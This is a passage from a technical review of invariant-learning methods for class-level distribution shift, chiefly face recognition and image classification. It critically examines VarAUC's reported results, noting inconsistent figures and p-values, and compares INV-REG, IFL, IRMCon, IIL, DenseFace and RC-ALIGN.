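The method changes both how training draws its pairs and what it penalises. Only the results for class sampling alone can separate the effects of these two changes.

In the simulation, sampling alone changed AUC by −0.004, +0.002 and −0.001 in the three shifts, so all of the improvement came from the VarAUC penalty. This is expected if every class has the same number of examples.

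The penalty also accounts for the gain on butterflies. Sampling alone did slightly worse than ERM on average, as its one-sided p-value of 0.7677 shows (a value above 0.5 means ERM did better).

On faces, sampling alone did beat ERM (p = 0.0154). The paper does not report the size of the gain, but the V-REx result suggests a rough figure. V-REx used a penalty weight of only 0.01 on faces, so a subset whose loss was three standard deviations above average counted just 3% more than an average one. This makes it almost the same as sampling alone, and it raised AUC by 0.010. If sampling alone did about as well, it accounted for roughly a third of VarAUC's gain of 0.031, and the penalty accounted for the rest. This split is only an estimate because none of the published tests directly compares VarAUC with sampling alone.

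The results without a shift also suggest that part of the gain on faces is unrelated to robustness, because every penalised method had a higher AUC than ERM even in the training population. CLOvE gained 0.027 there but only 0.011 after the shift, so it improved AUC in both populations but widened the gap between them from 0.160 to 0.176. V-REx left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.158. VarAUC reduced it to 0.139 on faces and from 0.083 to 0.034 on butterflies.

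Sampling by class could improve a network generally if some people have many more photographs than others. ERM draws photographs at random, so it trains most often on the most photographed people, whereas class sampling draws each person equally often. This is probably not the full explanation, since butterfly species are also unlikely to have equal numbers of pictures, and sampling alone did not help in the butterfly experiment.

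### Which pairs improved

The theory predicts that the benefit comes from pairs of two different minority classes, which rarely appear in ERM training. Slavutsky and Benjamini checked this on both sets of photographs by comparing the loss of each training pair under ERM with its loss under VarAUC. They did this separately for same-class and different-class pairs, and for the majority and the minority.

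Most different-class minority pairs had a lower loss with VarAUC than with ERM. The differences were smaller in the other three groups, and ERM did better on same-class pairs. So the penalty moved photographs of different blond people further apart, and those of different Nymphalidae species, as intended, but it grouped photographs of the same class less tightly.

At a fixed threshold, this could mean fewer false matches among blond people but more missed matches for everyone. Slavutsky and Benjamini don't report error rates at any threshold, so the size of this tradeoff is unknown.

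The analysis also used training pairs, so it cannot show whether the network learned features that separate new minority classes or partly memorised the ones it was trained on. Memorisation is a real possibility with butterflies, because a 10% minority of the dataset's 561 species contains at most 56. The higher AUC on new species shows that at least part of the improvement generalised.

### Figures that do not agree

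Some of the paper's statements conflict with its tables. The appendix says that both variance penalties, V-REx and VarAUC, did significantly better than the other approaches in the simulation with a 5% minority. But in the table, V-REx has an AUC of 0.729, just below ERM's 0.731. For the 30% minority, the text says that V-REx did slightly better than ERM after the shift, with an AUC of 0.911 against 0.902. In the table, V-REx scored 0.880 and ERM 0.883.

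The figures in the text match the results table of an earlier version of the paper, so Slavutsky and Benjamini probably updated the table without updating the description. The earlier results were much more favourable to the method:

| AUC after the shift | ERM | V-REx | VarAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% minority, earlier version | 0.738 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| 5% minority, final version | 0.731 | 0.729 | 0.767 |
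| 10% minority, earlier version | 0.797 | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| 10% minority, final version | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

With a 10% minority, VarAUC recovered 47% of the loss in the earlier version and 21% in the final one. The procedure for choosing settings changed between the versions, but V-REx has the same penalty weight and learning rate in both, so the new procedure cannot explain why it lost its advantage, and something else about the simulation must have changed. VarAUC came first in both versions whenever the minority was 10% or less, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gain.

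The p-values for V-REx in the six modified simulations raise a similar doubt. They are all 0.0041 or lower, although V-REx beat ERM by only 0.003 in the unmodified simulation. A paired test can detect a very small improvement if it is consistent enough, but these p-values would fit the earlier results better.

The number of repetitions is also unclear. The table of results for the photographs gives averages over five repetitions. On faces, ERM's AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the difference between VarAUC and ERM must have had a standard deviation close to VarAUC's own, at least 0.025. With five repetitions, an average difference of 0.031 would then give a p-value of at least 0.02 before the correction for multiple tests, but the reported value after correction is 0.0058. Ten repetitions would give about 0.002 before correction and 0.006 after it, so the p-values probably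 come from ten. If there were only five, the evidence on faces is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

More repetitions would have taken little compute. On a single GPU, one repetition with all the methods took about 11.5 hours on faces and 7.4 hours on butterflies, so twenty repetitions on faces would take less than ten days.

### Missing comparisons

Slavutsky and Benjamini say their work is, to their knowledge, the first to address this kind of generalisation under a shift in the class distribution, and ERM is the only baseline from outside their framework. They also tried dropout and a penalty on large weights, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, but saw no notable improvement under the shift.

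EIIL and XRM, which infer environments from a model's mistakes, are obvious alternatives. They could take pairs of photographs as inputs, with "same" and "different" as the labels. A network trained mostly on people with other hair colours would wrongly place many pairs of different blond people close together, and XRM would put those pairs in the environment of mistakes. Group DRO could then concentrate on them. This might work better than random subsets, few of which contain two blond people, or the environment of mistakes might mostly contain blurred photographs and people who look alike.

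Group DRO could also work directly on the class subsets by minimising the loss of the worst one. The experiments do not compare the method with this approach, or with a network trained on data balanced on the known attribute. The second comparison would show how much accuracy the method loses because the attribute is hidden.

The tests on photographs also turn a small minority into a large majority, but real shifts are often milder. The simulation with a 30% minority suggests that the penalty may not help when the shift is moderate, although it did little harm in that simulation.

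### No independent replication

No other research group appears to have published a replication of these results. Slavutsky and Benjamini's paper has had little follow-up so far, with three citations listed in the Hebrew University's research database.

The closest later work, which shares an author, is *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* by Slavutsky and Blei (2025). They also built environments from small random samples and penalised the variance of the training objective across them, but they sampled individual examples instead of classes, and they wanted a network to become less certain when its inputs differ from the training data.

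They proved that if every kind of input in the new population also occurs in the training data, then enough small samples will, with high probability, include one that closely resembles the new population. The proof does not show which sample that is, so they used the variance penalty to make the model work well on all of them. The same condition applies to sampling classes.

Three of their experiments used CelebA with only 500 training images. In one, the network predicted whether a person was blond while the share of pale-skinned people fell from 90% to 10%. In all three experiments, their method, VIDS, was more accurate than three other methods for estimating uncertainty. It was also more accurate than them in three more experiments with blurred or otherwise degraded photographs.

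These results suggest that small samples can be useful beyond verification, but they do not confirm the results on class-level shift, because the classes stayed the same between training and use. VIDS also changes how the network represents uncertainty, and none of the three rival methods builds environments, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the sampling, the penalty or that change.

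## Other methods that build environments from classes or identities

Random class sampling leaves it to chance whether an environment contains many minority classes. *Invariant Feature Regularization for Fair Face Recognition* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2023) instead searches for a division of the classes that exposes the network's weaknesses. Two related methods work with a fixed set of classes. One changes the mix of examples within each class, and the other treats each class as an environment.

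### INV-REG: searching for groups of people

Ma and colleagues trained on 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 celebrities, mostly Caucasian and mostly men. The photographs of each non-Caucasian person are less varied and often show the same hairstyle. A network can therefore tell these people apart by their hair in training, but it fails on new people whose hairstyle changes between photographs.

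Their method, INV-REG, uses no demographic labels. It has four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for one pass through the data.
2. Freeze it, and divide the people into two groups on which its losses differ as much as possible.
3. Train the network with the IRMv1 penalty across the two groups.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, keeping the earlier divisions. The main experiments used three divisions.

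The second step reverses V-REx. It searches for the division $P$ that maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(P) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\left(L_1(P), \dots, L_K(P)\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $L_k$ is a contrastive loss on the photographs in group $k$. EIIL also searches for the division that a frozen model handles worst, but it assigns each example separately. INV-REG keeps all of a person's photographs together, because attributes such as race and gender differ between people.

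No person belongs to both groups, so the IRMv1 penalty cannot compare predictions about the same person across environments. It can only detect differences such as a network's predictions being overconfident for men and underconfident for women.

The largest test used 1.6 million photographs of 242,000 people who are not celebrities, so both the individuals and the population were new. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that a 50-layer network accepted as matches at a fixed false-match rate. ArcFace is a standard loss for training face recognition networks.

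| Method | African | Caucasian | South Asian | East Asian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 74.5% | 84.4% | 81.5% | 53.3% | 73.4% |
| ArcFace with INV-REG | 77.0% | 85.3% | 82.9% | 54.9% | 75.0% |

Every group gained, but the gap between Caucasian and East Asian people shrank only from 31.2 to 30.4 points, so most of the benefit was a general improvement. A shortage of training classes cannot fully explain the low East Asian score, since the training data contained more East Asian people (about 11,000) than African (about 9,000) or South Asian people (about 8,000).

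Ma and colleagues found that the first division separated women from men, the second put Caucasian and South Asian men together, and the third may reflect hair texture. With another training loss, CIFP, the first division alone raised the average from 75.6% to 76.8% but slightly widened the spread between racial groups. Using all three raised the average to 77.2% and made the spread smaller than without INV-REG.

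Divisions based on race and gender, as estimated by pretrained classifiers, worked almost as well as the learned ones, reaching 74.8% with ArcFace. The experiments did not include a random division of the people, which would have shown how much the search contributes.

### IFL: changing the mix within each class

A dataset with the same number of pictures in every class can still contain many white doves and few brown ones. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) addresses this kind of imbalance with IFL, which resamples individual pictures within each class.

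IFL first trains an ordinary classifier and records its confidence in the correct class for every picture. It then builds two environments. The first samples the pictures of each class evenly. In the second, the 20% of pictures in each class with the lowest confidence make up 80% of that class, so on average each of them counts four times as much as in the first. If 10% of the doves are brown and all of them fall in the lowest-confidence 20%, brown doves make up 40% of the class in the second environment.

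The penalty is the distance between a picture's features $f(x)$ and the centre of its class $C_y$, which IFL averages over both environments:

$$R_{\text{IFL}} = \left\| f(x) - C_y \right\|$$

This discourages the network from representing white and brown doves differently. With only one environment, the centre is biased. For instance, if 90% of bananas in the data are yellow, pulling every banana towards the average makes the network rely more on yellow.

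Tang and colleagues tested IFL on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, all of which also appeared in training. For the results below, every class had the same number of training images. They balanced the test set across clusters of similar images within each class to approximate an even mix of attributes.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7% |
| Centre penalty with one environment | 40.0% |
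| IRM with two environments | 44.5% |
| IFL with two environments | 45.9% |
| IFL with three environments | 46.0% |
| Random data augmentation alone | 46.3% |
| IFL with random data augmentation | 52.1% |

Adding the second environment turned a loss of 1.7 points into a gain of 4.2. IRM also helped, but its training broke down in two of five runs. Data augmentation alone did slightly better than IFL, but combining them worked much better than either.

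It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the penalty, because the second environment also gives rare pictures more weight in the ordinary loss, and the main comparison has no run with both environments and no penalty. Low confidence can also have causes other than a rare attribute. Tang and colleagues exclude corrupted pictures from the problem, but real datasets contain wrong labels, and IFL would give mislabeled pictures extra weight.

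### IRMCon: using classes to learn the context

In *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2022) treated each class as an environment and used IRM to learn the misleading features in order to correct for them. Features that work the same way in every environment should then describe the context rather than the class, since a background such as grass looks the same whether a cow or a horse is standing on it.

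IRMCon trains a network to match each picture with an altered copy of itself and to distinguish it from other pictures of the same class. Every cat picture shows a cat, so the network has to use other features to tell them apart. An IRM penalty then requires the same measure of similarity to work well in every class. This discourages features that are useful in only some classes, such as the pattern of a cat's fur.

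A second classifier predicts the class from these context features alone. The main classifier then trains on reweighted examples, with the weight

$$w = \frac{\ell_t}{\ell_c + \ell_t}$$

where $\ell_c$ is the main classifier's loss on the example and $\ell_t$ is the context classifier's loss. Suppose $\ell_c$ is 0.5 for two cows. For the one on grass, context predicts the label well and $\ell_t$ is 0.1, so its weight is 0.17. For the one on a beach, $\ell_t$ is 2 and the weight is 0.8.

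Qi and colleagues tested the method on familiar classes in new contexts. One test used a ten-digit version of Coloured MNIST, in which each digit had its own colour in most training pictures. Learning from Failure (LfF), an earlier method, reweights examples using the mistakes of a biased classifier.

| Test | ERM | LfF | IRMCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, usual colour in 99.9% of training pictures | 20.4% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
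| Digits, usual colour in 95% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 92.2% |
| Human actions, usual background in 99% | 52.9% | 48.1% | 55.3% |
| PACS, without pretraining | 54.3% | 51.8% | 55.7% |

The gains were large on the digits but only 2.4 points on the photographs of actions and 1.4 points on PACS. All of these figures are optimistic because Qi and colleagues chose the models using 20% of the unbiased test set, a form of test-environment validation.

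In practice, IRMCon also still depends on a biased first model. When 99.9% of the pictures in a class have the same colour, a batch needs about 1,000 pictures of that class to include one exception. Qi and colleagues therefore used LfF's biased classifier to select more varied batches. The method can also fail when a context occurs in only one class. In the action photographs, swimming pools appear almost only with diving, so one cannot tell from the data whether the pool is part of the class.

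### Guided partitions and random subsets

The table compares the three methods with the random class subsets that Slavutsky and Benjamini used.

| Method | What it divides | What guides the division | Penalty | New classes in the test? | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INV-REG | People | Differences in a frozen network's loss | IRMv1 | Yes | 1.6 points |
| IFL | Pictures within each class | Low confidence in the correct class | Distance to a shared class centre | No | 4.2 points |
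| IRMCon | The data by class | Existing class labels | IRM on similarity within classes | No | 1.4 points on PACS |
| Random subsets | Classes | Chance | VarAUC | Yes | 0.031 AUC on faces |

The gains were measured on different tests and scales, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Only INV-REG and random subsets address class-level shift directly, and no published experiment compares them on the same data.

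A guided search can find a rare group much faster than random sampling. Suppose that 1% of 85,000 people share a hidden attribute. A search that separates these 850 people from everyone else creates an environment in which both people in every different-person pair have the attribute. Only one in 10,000 random two-person subsets contains two such people. Slavutsky and Benjamini used 150 subsets per iteration for faces, and at that rate such a subset appears about once every 67 iterations.

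But the search only finds differences that already affect the first network's loss. These may come from hair colour, blurred photographs or wrong labels, and the theorem from *ZIN* implies that which of them reflects an unstable feature cannot be determined from inputs and labels alone. If the losses are measured after the network has memorised the people in its training data, they may be low for all of those people, even though the network would do badly on new people with the rare attribute. XRM reduces this problem by evaluating each example with a network that did not train on it, and INV-REG could do the same by measuring losses on held-out people.

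Random subsets avoid this dependence on a first model, but most of them contain little information about a rare attribute, and they do not reveal the attribute. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* notes that the method does not explicitly model the hidden factors behind a shift. With INV-REG, a developer can at least examine what the members of each group have in common.

*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) later combined the two approaches, perhaps unintentionally, in a system for detecting faked photographs of faces. Its method, IIL, starts with six recorded groups, one for each combination of gender and three skin tones. It searches for the most difficult way to assign these groups to environments, then applies the IRMv1 penalty. The paper states that the search collapses unless the detector first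 trains normally for one pass through the data, because its losses are almost random until then.

In a smaller version of the experiment, the learned assignment did better than the six original groups on every measure. However, the published algorithm starts from a new random assignment for every batch and improves it with a single gradient step. If this step uses the stated learning rate of 0.00001, it would almost never move a group to a different environment. The improvement may therefore come from random regrouping rather than from the search.

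With full training, the largest gap in detection rate or false-positive rate between any two of the six groups was 1.5 points for IIL and 9.6 for the best earlier detector. IIL also balances the groups during sampling and directly penalises differences in false positives, so this improvement is not due to the environments alone. Training and testing used the same two classes, "real" and "fake".

### Comparing identities at one threshold

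*DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) questions a common measure of fairness between groups of people. Many face recognition studies, including the one on INV-REG, report how much accuracy varies between racial groups on a benchmark called RFW. The benchmark sets a separate threshold for each group, which a real system can rarely do. One network in the paper's comparison had a smaller spread of accuracy than another (0.53 points against 0.67) but larger differences between groups in false matches at a shared threshold.

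At a single threshold where 0.1% of different-person Caucasian pairs match, a strong network trained on 12 million photographs produced false matches 6.7 times as often for African faces as for Caucasian faces, 4.8 times as often for Asian faces and 5.4 times as often for Indian faces. INV-REG's lower spread on RFW, 0.41 points against 0.73 for ArcFace, is therefore little evidence that it would reduce these differences.

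DenseFace leaves the network unchanged and corrects its similarity scores. It compares each face with reference representations of 54,000 people and estimates how crowded the surrounding region is. In a crowded region, different people are closer together, so a given similarity score is weaker evidence of a match. The correction reduced the three ratios to 1.7, 1.2 and 1.4. The network still accepted 99.59% of same-person pairs on average when each group had a false-match rate of 0.1%.

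This correction does not solve the problem of a hidden attribute. It worked well only when the reference set contained equal numbers of people from each combination of race and gender. Its results also depended on the number of neighbours used to measure crowding. For one network, the false-match rate among African faces ranged from 0.03 times the Caucasian rate with ten neighbours to 4.9 times with 1,024. Choosing a suitable number requires test data with recorded groups.

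### When class proportions and inputs change together

Recent work on fixed classes has also begun to treat several shifts at once. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, consider environments that differ both in how common each class is and in how its examples look. They bound the risk in a new environment by

$$R^{\text{new}} \leq R^{\text{train}} + \sum_c \left|\pi_{\text{new}}(c) - \pi_{\text{train}}(c)\right| R^{\text{train}}_c + L\sum_c \pi_{\text{new}}(c)\,W_c$$

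Here $\pi(c)$ is the proportion of class $c$, $R^{\text{train}}_c$ is the training risk on that class, and $W_c$ is the distance between its features in training and in the new environment. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the features. If a class with a training risk of 0.5 grows from 1% to 20% of the data, it adds 0.095 to the bound even if its examples look the same as before.

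RC-ALIGN uses recorded environments. It repeatedly leaves one out, adapts the network to the others and checks the result on the one left out. An alignment loss pulls each example towards the centres of its class in other environments. On four DomainBed collections, it averaged 73.0% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for ERM.

On five datasets with very unequal class sizes, RC-ALIGN averaged 81.7%, ERM 77.6% and IRM 76.8%. These tests may not involve new environments, since ERM scored 97.1% on the version of PACS with unequal class sizes but 85.5% on the standard version, which tests on an unseen style.

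The theory supports the alignment loss less than Yeom and colleagues suggest. They prove that the average feature distance is at most the alignment loss plus two other terms, one of which is the diameter of the feature space. No distance can exceed that diameter, so the inequality would hold for any non-negative loss. The alignment loss has better evidence from one image collection, where its correlation with the gap between test and training error was 0.69.

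As with IRM and V-REx, the bound covers class-level shift only if the developer switches to pairs of photographs, because a new person has no training risk $R^{\text{train}}_c$ and no training features from which to measure $W_c$.
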